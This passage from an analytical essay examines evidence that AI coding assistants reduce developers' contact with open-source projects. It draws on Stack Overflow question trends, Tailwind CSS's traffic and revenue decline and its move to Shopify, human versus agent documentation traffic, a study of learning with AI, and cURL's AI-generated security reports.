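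Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller site in the same network, serves developers working with the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, but AI may not be the only cause. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) notes that questions had already fallen by 64 percent in the cryptocurrency slump of 2018 to 2020, and that another slump began in 2022. The site's data alone cannot separate the effect of that second slump from the effect of AI assistants. Stack Overflow covers so much of programming that a slump in one industry could not have caused a similar decline there.

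### Answers, visits and active users

Answers have also fallen, probably by more than questions. Learner reports that the response rate, once around 80 percent, has halved. Taking his figures at their limits, about 80,000 of 100,000 monthly questions would once have received a response, compared with fewer than 600 in June 2026. The comparison somewhat overstates the decline because the newest questions had had little time to receive a response.

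The response rate was also falling before AI. simov-labs finds that the share of questions with an accepted answer, meaning one the asker marked as solving the problem, fell from 85 percent in 2008 to 23 percent in 2022. According to *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions*, the number of such questions fell by 26 percent after ChatGPT's release, from 212,775 before it to 157,187 after. On the Ethereum site, the median wait for a first answer grew from 3.35 hours in 2022 to 12.83 hours in 2025, but experts had begun to withdraw earlier. Users with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote 53.5 percent of accepted answers there in 2020 and 10.9 percent in 2022.

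Visits held up much better than posts, at least at first. In 2023 a graph circulated on social media that some people read as a 35 or 50 percent fall in traffic. Stack Overflow (2023) replied that changes to its cookies and analytics software had distorted the graph, and that traffic that year was only about 5 percent below 2022. It did report a drop of about 14 percent in April 2023, which it attributed to developers trying GPT-4. A high-reputation user objected in the comments that questions and answers had fallen by more than 70 percent since May 2020. Both can be right because, as Orosz explains in The Pragmatic Engineer, most visitors come from search engines and read old pages. They keep coming for a while after people stop posting, but search engines send fewer of them as the pages become outdated.

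Three years later, the company's senior vice-president of community offered a different defence in a statement reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). She or he said that critics were confusing a change in how people get knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. The reprinted text gives no traffic figure, but it reports that 64 percent of respondents to the 2026 developer survey visit the site less often for simple questions. Developers also report asking more advanced questions and coming to check AI answers. The survey received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, according to Stack Overflow (2026).

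Developers are posting fewer advanced questions on Stack Overflow, though the questions they ask may be harder on average. Han and colleagues classed 15 percent of the Python questions posted before ChatGPT's release as advanced. If that share was typical of the site, people posted about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022. In September 2026, they posted 969 questions in total.

Much less is known about how many people still take part. In 2019 the co-founder Joel Spolsky wrote in the Joel on Software post *The next CEO of Stack Overflow* that more than 125,000 people wrote answers each month across the whole network. The number on Stack Overflow has surely fallen since then, because there are now so few questions to answer. According to *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024), new registrations did not clearly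 drop right after ChatGPT's release, but they stayed below 200,000 a month from June 2023. Registrations are a poor guide to activity, however, since many people sign up and never post.

Studies disagree about who has left. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Du and colleagues studied seven communities in the wider network. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports that they found the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by almost half where AI answers questions best, with little change among committed regulars. Different communities may have lost different people. For open source, losing newcomers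 could do more lasting damage, because most of today's experts began by asking basic questions.

### Where the questions went

Maintainers may not lose anything when users stop asking questions on Stack Overflow, because many projects run their own Discord server or use GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to a project's code. Users who ask there are in closer contact with the people who wrote the package. But maintainers don't see the questions that users ask a chatbot.

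Some developers moved to chat groups, but Orosz gives no numbers, and conversations on Discord are hard for outsiders to count or search. He dates the move to around 2020, so it may well explain part of the earlier decline, but it is unlikely to explain the sudden drop after November 2022 unless a second, larger wave left just as ChatGPT was released. KIberblick recommends asking questions on GitHub Discussions so that others can find the answers, but gives no figures on whether people are doing so.

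Reddit is easier to check, but neither Burtch and colleagues nor Ibrahim and Zaki found clear signs of an influx there. Ibrahim and Zaki also checked whether AI-written posts were inflating the totals, and found that the share of such posts rose only two or three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. They cite a study by Zhang, Cui and Zhang that found Google's AI summaries increased comments on Reddit by 12 percent without a detectable change in posts.

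This, together with the 64 percent who visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, makes it likely that most of the questions lost since 2022 are no longer asked in public. That is an inference, because nobody has followed the same developers from Stack Overflow to wherever they ask now. Some questions may also have disappeared because an agent fixed the problem before its user noticed it. Stack Overflow has begun testing a service on which AI agents exchange solutions. If it catches on, some of these exchanges will become public again, but maintainers would be reading messages between agents.

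## Tailwind CSS: more downloads, fewer questions, less documentation traffic and less revenue

Losing public questions harms a maintainer only if attention or income is lost too. Tailwind CSS is the only package for which the January preprint has data on downloads, public questions, documentation traffic and revenue, so it is the only case where the paper could trace a loss of contact with developers to a loss of money.

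### A free package with a shop in its documentation

CSS (Cascading Style Sheets) is the language that controls how a web page looks. Developers traditionally write named style rules in a separate file. Tailwind instead supplies many ready-made classes, most of which do one thing, and developers write them directly into the page. For example, `text-center` centres text and `mt-4` adds some space above an element. Few people remember all the classes, so users have good reason to keep returning to the documentation.

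Adam Wathan began Tailwind CSS more than nine years ago for his own use. By 2025, 51 percent of respondents to the State of CSS survey used it, according to BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* (2026). The websites of ChatGPT, Reddit and X use it. It is free under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use.

Wathan's company, Tailwind Labs, made its money from website templates and pre-designed components, such as menus and pricing tables. Customers paid roughly $300 to $400 once for permanent access. The company advertised these products in the documentation, which Wathan says was the only way people found out about them. In *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, an early 2026 interview on the podcast Startups for the Rest of Us, host Rob Walling recalled that the company took in millions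 of dollars a year. It had eight people at its largest.

Few projects fit the preprint's assumption about rewards so well, because Tailwind Labs could sell only to people who visited its website.

### Downloads and questions in the preprint's chart

Figure 2a of the preprint shows weekly npm downloads of Tailwind rising steadily while weekly Stack Overflow questions tagged tailwind-css decline. Koren and colleagues index both series to their March 2025 averages, so a value of 150 means 50 percent more than that month's average. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal vertical distances represent equal percentage changes.

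The two lines meet around March 2025 because "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" sets both to 100 there, so their meeting doesn't show that anything happened that month. Indexing also hides how few questions there were. In 2025, Stack Overflow received about 2,100 questions a week across all languages and tools, and a single styling package can have accounted for only a small part of them. Small weekly counts vary by chance. A tag could fall from 20 questions one week to 12 the next, a 40 percent drop, without any underlying change, so the line's long-term slope is more reliable than any few months of it.

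A bigger problem is that questions fell across the whole site, by 73 percent in 2025 alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weekly questions fell from 10,000 to 2,700 on the site and from 100 to 27 under the Tailwind tag. The tag's share would stay at 1 percent, so its fall would not be evidence of anything specific to Tailwind. If the tag had dropped to 15 instead, its share would have nearly halved, and that would need an explanation specific to Tailwind. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" shows the site-wide fall in the neighbouring panel but does not calculate the tag's share.

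So the falling line in Figure 2a largely reflects the overall decline of Stack Overflow and should not count as independent evidence. It does show that Tailwind's growth did not offset that decline. Even with a constant share of the site's questions, a package with a growing number of users would get fewer public questions per user. Some of those users may have asked elsewhere, though. The figure excludes Tailwind's own discussion forum on GitHub, where the maintainers can see the questions.

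#### What npm counts

The rise in downloads needs equally careful interpretation, because npm counts every copy of a package it sends out, whether a person or a machine requested it. Some requests come from people installing the package for the first time, but many come from machines. Automated builds reassemble and test a program after every change, and a fresh build machine often downloads every package again. Mirrors, servers that keep their own copy of the registry, download new versions whether or not anyone wants them. Coding agents often work in temporary environments that start out empty, so they install the same packages again for each new task. Caches lower the count, since a company that stores packages on its own server can supply hundreds of machines from one download.

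In the restaurant website example, again with invented numbers, if the developer changes the site five times a week and each change triggers a build that fetches everything again, she adds five downloads a week. With an agent making 40 small changes a week, she adds 40, though there is still only one website and one developer.

Tailwind's published totals suggest that something like this has happened on a large scale. Tech Issues Today's *Developer tool company AI destroys revenue* (2026) reported 75 million downloads a month in January 2026, or about 17 million a week. *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* (Wathan, 2026) reported over 110 million installs a week in September, more than six times as many. The comparison is rough because neither source gives its counting method and the January figure is second-hand. But half of the surveyed developers already used Tailwind, so its number of human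 users can hardly have grown sixfold in eight months.

Some of the growth in downloads may well come from new people. In Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, another interview from early 2026, Wathan said that all the AI tools produce code that uses Tailwind. Someone who has never heard of CSS can therefore end up with Tailwind in her first website. She adds to the downloads but not to the documentation's readers, yet she hasn't stopped reading the documentation, because she would probably never have built the site without AI. A fall in visits or questions per download is therefore weak evidence that anyone has changed their habits. A fall in total visits is better evidence, and the preprint relies on Wathan for that.

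### The pull request and the layoffs

Wathan's figures became public through an argument over a pull request in which a contributor, quantizor, proposed adding an llms.txt file to Tailwind's website. According to the proposal's description, which the developer Walker reposted, the file would contain the text of every documentation page, without formatting code, so that language models could read it easily. An agent could then fetch the file instead of a person visiting the site.

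Many users had asked for something like it. Wathan told Tighten that he let the proposal sit for about six months because he expected it to reduce traffic further. He thought it would help users but hurt the business, and he disliked being in that position.

On 6 January 2026, Tailwind Labs laid off three of its four engineers. The next day, someone complained that nobody had dealt with the pull request. In the comments that followed, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Wathan wrote that documentation traffic was down about 40 percent from early 2023, that revenue was "down close to 80%", and that Tailwind was growing faster than ever. He attributed the layoffs to "the brutal impact AI has had on our business".

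He had not realized how bad things were until he plotted the company's revenue over the Christmas break. It was falling by about $15,000 a month, slowly enough that each month had seemed like the lowest point. At that rate, the company would be unable to meet payroll within six or seven months. Tailwind Labs had no investors' money to fall back on, so he cut costs while it could still afford generous severance pay.

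Wathan had little to gain from making his own company look weak, but his figures are round, and "traffic" might mean visitors, visits or page views. If the same number of people visit but look up two classes instead of ten, page views fall sharply while the number of visitors holds steady. Wathan also told Startups for the Rest of Us that early 2023 was the company's best period ever for revenue, and any fall looks largest when measured from a peak.

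Coding agents do not easily explain the timing. Wathan described a gradual decline that began in early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT and about two years before agents came into wide use. He mentioned no sudden break in 2025. If AI was the main cause, much of the early decline must have come from people asking chatbots for help or code snippets, as on Stack Overflow, rather than from agents choosing and installing packages.

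### How much of the loss came from traffic

The fall in documentation traffic explains part of the fall in revenue, but the two falls differ in size. Much of the coverage presented them as cause and effect. *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models* (Gooding, 2026) linked the loss of revenue to language models drawing traffic away from the documentation, where developers discover the paid products.

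Wathan's comment gives early 2023 as the starting point for traffic only. Since he later placed the revenue peak at the beginning of 2023, the two falls very probably share a baseline. Setting both to 100 at that point gives:

| | Early 2023 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation traffic | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| Revenue | 100 | 20 | −80% |
| Revenue per visit | 1.00 | 0.33 | −67% |

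If revenue per visit had stayed the same, the drop in visits would have reduced revenue to 60 percent of its earlier level. Revenue fell to 20 percent, so revenue per visit must have fallen to about a third of what it was. Walling, however, remembered Wathan saying that revenue was down perhaps 70 percent, which would mean revenue per visit fell by half.

An average can mislead if the people who stopped visiting were the ones who used to buy. But lost traffic could explain the whole fall in revenue only if the 40 percent of visits that disappeared had brought in 80 percent of the revenue, making each lost visit worth six times as much as each remaining one. The visits a chatbot replaces most easily are quick checks of a class name by people who already use Tailwind and have seen the advertisement many times. Some newcomers, who were the likeliest buyers, have surely stopped visiting too,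 since an agent can now introduce them to Tailwind without the website, but they probably don't explain a sixfold difference.

If the lost visits were worth about as much as the remaining ones, the 40 percent fall in traffic accounts for at most half of the 80 percent fall in revenue. Headlines favoured the larger revenue figure, but the traffic figure is more relevant to whether developers have less contact with the project.

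### Why each visit earned less

In the Tighten interview, Wathan said that Tailwind had two problems at once. Fewer people found the paid products because fewer read the documentation, and people who would once have bought a component were having an AI make it instead. The second problem can reduce sales even if developers visit the documentation as often as before. A developer might see the templates there but not buy them because Claude can produce a decent pricing table in a minute.

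This matters for the preprint because its theory is about users who never reach the project. If AI replaces the paid product directly, the maintainer is just as badly off, but the cause is ordinary competition, and restoring the lost documentation traffic would not restore all of the revenue.

A little evidence suggests that other sellers have faced the same competition. Walling, whose company TinySeed invests in small software businesses, said AI was also badly hurting the handful of them that sell components to developers, because customers no longer think of buying a component. Wathan said Laracasts, which sells video lessons for programmers, was struggling to interest people in lessons on new features. Both reports are second-hand and lack figures.

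Tailwind's pricing made any slowdown worse, because a company that sells one-time licences depends on new customers. For example, a company that sells 1,000 licences a month at $300 each earns $300,000. If most of the people who might want a licence already have one, and only 400 new customers buy one that month, revenue drops to $120,000, even if every earlier customer still uses the product. Wathan thinks something like this happened to Tailwind. He said developers were still discovering it and switching from other tools in early 2023, but by the time of the interview it seemed to have saturated its market.

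Walling argued that revenue would have fallen far more slowly with an annual fee. Wathan doubted this. He expected that individual customers would have subscribed, downloaded all the templates and cancelled, and that those who preferred AI would have cancelled anyway. He conceded that team subscriptions might have made a substantial difference. Neither view can be tested, but a saturated market would have hurt a business built on one-time sales even without ChatGPT.

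Saturation and Wathan's statement that Tailwind was growing faster than ever can both be true if most of the growth came from repeated installs by machines and from people who got Tailwind from an AI tool, since neither leads to many template sales.

He also named competition from other people. At the peak, few companies sold similar products and there were fewer free, open-source alternatives. Both kinds of competition grew afterwards, and by 2025 a visitor who wanted a ready-made menu could get one free from more places.

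All of these causes were at work over the same three years, so one company's revenue can't show how much each contributed. It would help a lot to know what share of documentation readers clicked through to the paid products and what share of those then bought, but Wathan has published neither figure. If clicks per reader held steady while purchases per click collapsed, the products had become less appealing, whether because of AI or free rivals. Wathan was more measured about the cause on Startups for the Rest of Us than in the GitHub thread, saying that AI was a big part of the story but not necessarily all of it.

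### Sponsors, then Shopify

The layoffs brought in the sponsors that Tailwind had struggled to find. Wathan had discussed the problem on his podcast, and the episode spread widely along with the GitHub comment. On 8 January, Google's AI Studio team and Gumroad, a platform for selling digital goods, announced their support. PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* reported that the partnership Gumroad joined cost $5,000 a month. Partners got their logo on Tailwind's homepage and priority for their bug reports.

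Within a few months, sponsorships alone covered the company's reduced expenses. Wathan was grateful, but he told Tighten that companies cut sponsorships first when times are hard, and that rescuing Tailwind had been good publicity for firms that wanted to look like "the good guys" of AI. He did not want the company to depend on the sponsors staying, so he started work on ui.sh, a subscription product meant to help AI tools produce better-looking interfaces.

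That plan ended on 9 September 2026, when Wathan announced that Tailwind Labs was joining Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company that had been one of the first large businesses to build with Tailwind. The companies did not disclose the terms. Tailwind CSS keeps its MIT licence, and the same team continues to maintain it. Existing customers keep what they bought, but the company has closed both the templates and ui.sh to new customers. Wathan said, "we'll no longer be trying to grow the business around Tailwind".

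The business that depended on documentation readers has ended, but Shopify now pays for the package it used to fund. This is a better outcome than "kills" suggests, though few maintainers can count on it. Shopify had built a very important part of its software on Tailwind and had an obvious interest in keeping the team at work. Bleasel gives two similar cases. Anthropic bought Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that made no revenue by its creator's account, and OpenAI announced a deal to buy Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. Both buyers could have copied the code for free, and Bleasel thinks they were paying for the people who understood it.

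After the sale, Tailwind is also no longer useful as a test. It has no paid products open to new customers, so the number of people reading the documentation now has little effect on what the maintainers earn.

### How typical Tailwind is

The broadest evidence on the income of open-source businesses points the other way. In *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026*, published on 10 November 2026, 72 percent of respondents reported that AI had been a net positive for them. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many large open-source projects, and the investment firm Serena Capital surveyed 225 founders and leaders of companies built around open-source software.

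Among companies that responded to AI by changing how much of their core product was open, nearly twice as many opened more of it as closed more of it. A survey taken this early cannot refute the preprint's long-run prediction of less sharing, and many of these companies have income that does not depend on people reading their documentation. Still, if AI were already pushing open-source businesses to close their code, this survey is one place where the effect should have appeared.

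The 72 percent figure is uncertain and may be too high. Companies that have closed do not answer surveys, and founders looking for customers or investors have an incentive to sound optimistic. The remaining 28 percent presumably includes people who saw no net effect as well as those who saw harm. With 225 answers, the margin of error would be about six points either way if the sample were random, but samples in surveys of this type seldom are.

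The question was also very broad. A company can lose half its documentation readers in the same year that AI makes its programmers more productive or increases demand for its service, and its founder would truthfully answer that the net effect was positive. The result is therefore little evidence of whether contact has fallen, but it is a reason not to assume that other open-source businesses have lost revenue as Tailwind did.

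Most commercial open-source companies probably sell something quite different from what Tailwind Labs sells. According to the Linux Foundation, developers adopt the free software, executives buy the paid version, and most companies have two or more sources of revenue. Many also have venture funding, whereas Tailwind Labs funded itself and sold most of its products for a few hundred dollars each. In *The State of Commercial Open Source 2025*, Boysel, Lavergne and Trifiro (2025) counted an average of $9 billion a year in venture investment across some 250 deals, or $36 million a deal, though a few enormous investments in AI companies pull the average up.

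Supabase, an open-source database service, is nearly Tailwind's opposite. Bleasel reports that AI tools create more than 60 percent of its new databases. An agent can write a pricing table, but an application still needs a database running somewhere, and agents often choose the version that Supabase hosts. Human contact with Supabase may be falling as fast as with Tailwind, but the agents bring in users who may become paying customers. The 60 percent is a share of new databases, so it doesn't measure how much Supabase earns from them.

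Cal.com, which sells hosted scheduling software, was less comfortable with AI and closed its source code in April 2026. It said it feared that AI tools would find security weaknesses in code that anyone could read. This loss for open source, which the company attributed to AI, had nothing to do with developers reading less documentation.

Slashdot readers argued over the same question when the site covered the preprint in February. In one of the highest-rated comments, a reader objected that projects funded through their documentation are a minority, and that support contracts and corporate contributors matter far more. Others replied that those sources do provide most of the money, but that most open-source projects are small, and many of those are funded only by a donation link or an advertisement on a documentation page. They have a point, since the Linux Foundation surveyed companies,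 and its sample would not be expected to include a maintainer who relies on a donation button.

No comparable figures exist for these small projects. Wathan's numbers attracted so much attention partly because hardly anyone else has published revenue and documentation traffic for the same package over the same years. Even large projects may not have the data. In a forum thread titled *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??*, a member of the community around Django, a widely used web framework, worried that a fall in traffic like Tailwind's would make it harder to attract sponsors, who pay partly to be seen by the site's readers. The poster could not tell whether traffic had fallen because, as far as they knew, Django did not measure it.

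## Documentation reading beyond Tailwind

Few maintainers know whether their documentation has lost readers the way Tailwind's did. Wathan's 40 percent still appears to be the only published figure for such a drop at a single package. The other evidence is less direct and comes from scattered traffic reports, surveys of where developers look things up, and an experiment that recorded programmers' screens as they learned a new package.

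### Which uses of documentation leave a trace

Before AI, a documentation site's traffic was a reasonable guide to how many people were reading it. Now an agent can fetch a page for a user who never sees it, so the visit is counted even though no one read the page. A model can also answer a question from what it learned in training, without visiting the site.

| How the developer gets the answer | What reaches the documentation site | What the developer sees of the site |
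|---|---|---|
| Opens the page in a browser | A visit from a person | The page, with any advertisements |
| An agent fetches the page while working | A request from a machine | Usually nothing |
| A model answers from its training data | Nothing at the time, though a crawler copied the page earlier | Nothing |
| An agent reads files installed with the package | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the first two leave a record that the project can see at the time. From an agent's request, the maintainer can at least learn which page somebody's task required, but not how many people are involved, since one agent may fetch the same page many times in an afternoon. A single copy of a page in training data can be used for any number of later answers.

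Suppose a hypothetical site had 1,000 visits a day, all from people, and now has 600 from people and 600 from agents. Total traffic has risen 20 percent, but human visits have fallen 40 percent. Whether the maintainer notices the decline depends on how they count visits. Server logs record every request, but many analytics services count a visit only when a script on the page runs in a browser, so they miss agents that download just the text. Traffic figures from two projects can therefore measure different things.

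Wikipedia's human page views fell 8 percent in a year, according to Lacsina's *From clicks to chat*, but the decline became visible only after the Wikimedia Foundation tightened its rules for identifying bots. Most open-source projects have nobody to do that kind of analysis.

### Traffic at other projects

Read the Docs hosts documentation for many open-source projects, so a general collapse in reading should show up in its traffic. In January 2025, its co-founder Eric Holscher wrote in *Stack Overflow’s decline* that "so far we haven't seen a huge decrease in traffic". Stack Overflow had already lost most of its question volume by then. Holscher thought official documentation might hold up better than a question site because people still need an authoritative reference. But he gave no numbers, did not separate people from bots, and wrote before coding agents were widely used.

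MDN Web Docs, the standard reference for web technologies such as CSS and JavaScript, would be another good place to look. Open Web Docs, a non-profit that employs writers to work on MDN, gives no figure for readers in its *Impact and Transparency Report 2025*. The report counts 3,158 merged pull requests to MDN's main content that year and 723 contributors, 558 of whom contributed only once. Open Web Docs forecasts a $140,000 deficit for 2026, but it is funded by memberships and grants, and it attributes its difficulties to a hard period for open-source funding across the industry.

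Django's community also had no traffic figures when it discussed the Tailwind news. One participant in *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??* looked at the project's seven top-tier sponsors and found that only three used links that could show a visitor came from Django. The others may sponsor Django out of goodwill or to attract staff, in which case losing readers would have little effect on their sponsorship.

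The nearest parallel to Tailwind comes from Grafana, which makes open-source software for monitoring computer systems. In *What We're No Longer Seeing*, Averick (2026) reports figures that David Allen, Grafana's head of developer relations, presented at FOSDEM, a large open-source conference. Allen had come to expect the community to grow by 8 to 18 percent every quarter. Then one quarter the number dropped 27 percent, although Grafana was still gaining users. Organic (unpaid) traffic to its community spaces fell by roughly 30 percent. Averick attributes this to people taking their questions to language models. That is plausible, but people use community spaces to ask each other for help, so the figures are closer to the Stack Overflow evidence than to a measure of documentation reading.

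Websites of all kinds have also been losing visitors from search engines. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that, over two years, visits from search fell 60 percent at small publishers, 47 percent at medium-sized ones and 22 percent at large ones. Small publishers are those with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, a range that would include many packages' documentation sites. If such a site got two-thirds of its visits from search and lost 60 percent of those, its total traffic would fall 40 percent even if none of its users had ever used a coding agent.

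AI may have caused much of that loss too, since search engines now show AI-written summaries above their links. But a developer who reads a summary instead of the page may still choose the package and install it herself. A fall in documentation traffic is therefore weak evidence about coding agents unless the site also has data on where its lost visitors used to come from.

#### Visits by agents

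Two companies that host documentation, Mintlify and GitBook, have published separate figures for human and machine readers. Both sell tools for making documentation readable by AI, so they benefit if customers believe that machines are the new audience. Their figures are worth following up but are not firm evidence.

In *The state of agent traffic in documentation (March 2026)*, Mintlify's co-founder Wang (2026) analysed 30 days of requests to the sites the company hosts. Coding agents made 45.3 percent of the requests and browsers made 45.8 percent. Claude Code and Cursor accounted for nearly all the agent traffic. Mintlify distinguished agents from browsers by the user-agent header, which a program sends to identify itself. An agent that operates an ordinary browser sends the browser's header, so some of the requests counted as browser traffic may have come from agents.

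Even with a large margin of error, this is far above the level elsewhere on the web. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025, based on data from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for AI access. TollBit also found that crawling for training data fell by about 15 percent between the second and fourth quarters of that year, while visits by bots that look up pages to answer a user's question rose by about 33 percent. If documentation sites saw the same shift, their traffic logs now record more of the reading that AI does for users.

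None of this shows that people read less. A site with 100 human visits a day that gains 100 agent visits goes from entirely human traffic to half human without losing a reader. GitBook reports that AI systems went from less than 10 percent of its documentation readership at the start of 2025 to over 40 percent by the end. It also gives the growth in AI page views, which makes a rough check on human reading possible. Taking 100 page views in January as the starting point, and treating GitBook's limits as exact values:

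| | AI views | Human views | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| December, if AI views were 5 times as high | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| December, if AI views rose by 500% | 60 | 90 | 40% |

GitBook describes the growth as "over 500% or 5x", but a rise of 500 percent means six times as many views. If the multiple was five, human views fell by a sixth, and if it was six, they did not change. The true figure could lie outside this range, because "less than 10" and "over 40" are only limits, and the number of sites GitBook hosts may have changed during the year. GitBook must have the human counts, since it calculated the shares from them. Publishing them for a fixed set of sites would allow a much better test than anything currently available.

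### What developers report

Surveys suggest that most developers still use documentation, though many now try AI first. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), technical documentation was the most common resource for learning to code, at 68 percent. That share was down from 2024, as were the shares for Stack Overflow and other online resources, while the share for AI tools rose from 37 to 44 percent.

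Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports on a smaller survey from February 2026, designed with OpenAI and answered by almost 900 people. By then, 64 percent were using AI to learn. AI was the first step for 36 percent of early-career developers and 39 percent of mid-career developers. Among experienced developers, 30 percent started with documentation and 29 percent with AI.

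Only 1 percent used AI alone, and 58 percent used both AI and technical documentation. Stack Overflow concludes that developers are adding a validation step instead of replacing their old sources. That may be right, but its charts cover resources people used in the last three years, so someone who read documentation in 2023 and has relied entirely on an agent since 2025 would presumably count as using both.

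The February survey also found that the share of developers using eight or more learning resources dropped from about 49 percent in 2024 to 9 percent in 2025 and 7 percent in 2026. Habits are unlikely to have changed that much in a single year. The answer options had changed, and Stack Overflow had to adjust the 2024 responses to make them comparable. Developers who did not use AI were also using fewer resources, so AI cannot fully explain any real decline.

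Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, in the full survey, 83 percent of respondents look for answers by searching online and 70 percent by asking an AI. When they need a specific answer, 72 percent go to the people they work with, 63 percent to the code and 60 percent to documentation. The 60 percent does not show a decline from 68 percent in 2025, because the 2025 question was about learning to code. It may also include companies' internal documentation, which has nothing to do with open-source projects.

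Many developers have a reason to check AI output. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 48 percent said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and 93 percent said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources. But developers who want citations may not click on them, and running the code is often a quicker check than reading about it.

The survey is biased towards people who still use Stack Overflow, as Our World in Data also points out, and they have probably kept other old reading habits. Even with a perfect sample, these questions would miss most of the change that the January preprint is about, because a developer who used to open ten documentation pages a day and now opens one a month can truthfully give the same answer in both years.

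### An experiment with an unfamiliar package

Watching people work avoids relying on their memory. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn a new package with or without an AI assistant. Shen did the research on a fellowship run by Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Tamkin works there.

The package was Trio, an open-source Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something such as a server's reply. The participants came from a crowd-work platform and received $150 each. All had more than a year of Python experience and had tried AI assistants, but none had used Trio.

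Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and retrieving records while handling any that were missing. Both groups could search the web and had instructions that explained the necessary concepts with examples. The 26 people in the AI group also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz about Trio without using AI.

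The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points, which is about 15 percent of the total rather than 17. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01), and it was widest on debugging questions. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, which was not a statistically significant difference. Four people ran out of time on the second task, though, all of them in the group without AI.

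How people used the assistant varied a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI group into six patterns:

| What participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
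| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working. People who ask for explanations may already be more curious or skilled, so the table does not show that asking for explanations would have raised the low scorers' results.

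Shen and Tamkin logged each web search and its wording while annotating the recordings, but they do not report how many searches each group made or whether anyone opened Trio's documentation. The instructions also gave participants less reason to consult it than they would have had at work.

The questions people asked the assistant suggest, though, that it may have replaced some documentation reading. People asked for explanations 79 times and for code 51 times, and 21 of the 25 people whose recordings were available asked for at least one explanation. One asked whether Trio's sleep function accepts fractions of a second. A reference page supplies that kind of fact, and without the assistant this person would have had to look it up or try it out.

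Participants also hit fewer errors with AI, a median of one compared with three without it, and errors involving Trio's own concepts were much rarer in the AI group. Programmers often turn to the documentation when they hit an error, so AI may reduce reading simply by preventing errors.

One participant in the AI group said they felt lazy and read the introduction to Trio and its code examples less closely than usual. This one comment is the study's most direct evidence that AI displaced reading. The introduction was probably part of the task instructions, so reading it less closely would not have affected Trio's traffic.

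A GPT-4o chat window is also very different from the coding agents of late 2026. Participants had to decide what to ask and then paste or type the code themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which demand less of the user, to harm learning more, but they did not test one.

Repeating the experiment with agents and a proper count of page visits would be difficult. In the first pilot study, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent did so in the second, despite more explicit instructions. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings to get a clean comparison. But they have published their annotated transcripts, so anyone could count the web searches in the two groups without recruiting new participants.

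## Issue trackers and maintainers: fewer useful contacts, more unwanted ones

Filing a bug report takes more effort than opening a documentation page, and it puts a developer in touch with the package's maintainer. Koren and his co-authors argue that people who build software through AI often don't file these reports. But their only related figure, from Stenberg, is that 20 percent of cURL's security reports are junk, which suggests more contact with maintainers.

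A project could get fewer useful reports and more unwanted ones at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calendar package used to get ten bug reports a month from people who had built something with it. All ten were worth acting on, and occasionally a reporter stayed to help. Now agents work around most of the bugs, so only four of these reports arrive. Meanwhile, 20 strangers run AI tools over the code and submit whatever the tools report, and three of their reports are worth acting on. Someone counting issues would think contact had more than doubled, from ten reports to 24, but the maintainer gets only seven useful reports and no new helpers.

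### cURL's security reports

cURL is the best-documented case because Stenberg often publishes figures. They cover vulnerability reports, which claim that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the code, and not the ordinary bug reports that users file. From 2019, cURL ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid out more than $90,000 for 81 of them.

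The preprint's 20 percent figure comes from a post that month, *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). "Slop" commonly means low-quality AI-generated material. At the time, cURL received an average of about two vulnerability reports a week, and only about 5 percent of that year's reports had been genuine. Stenberg also described a growing amount of "human slop", which he often suspected was AI-written but could not immediately identify as such. The 20 percent therefore covers only the reports he could recognise as AI-generated, and AI probably had a part in more.

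Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team for half an hour to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for cURL.

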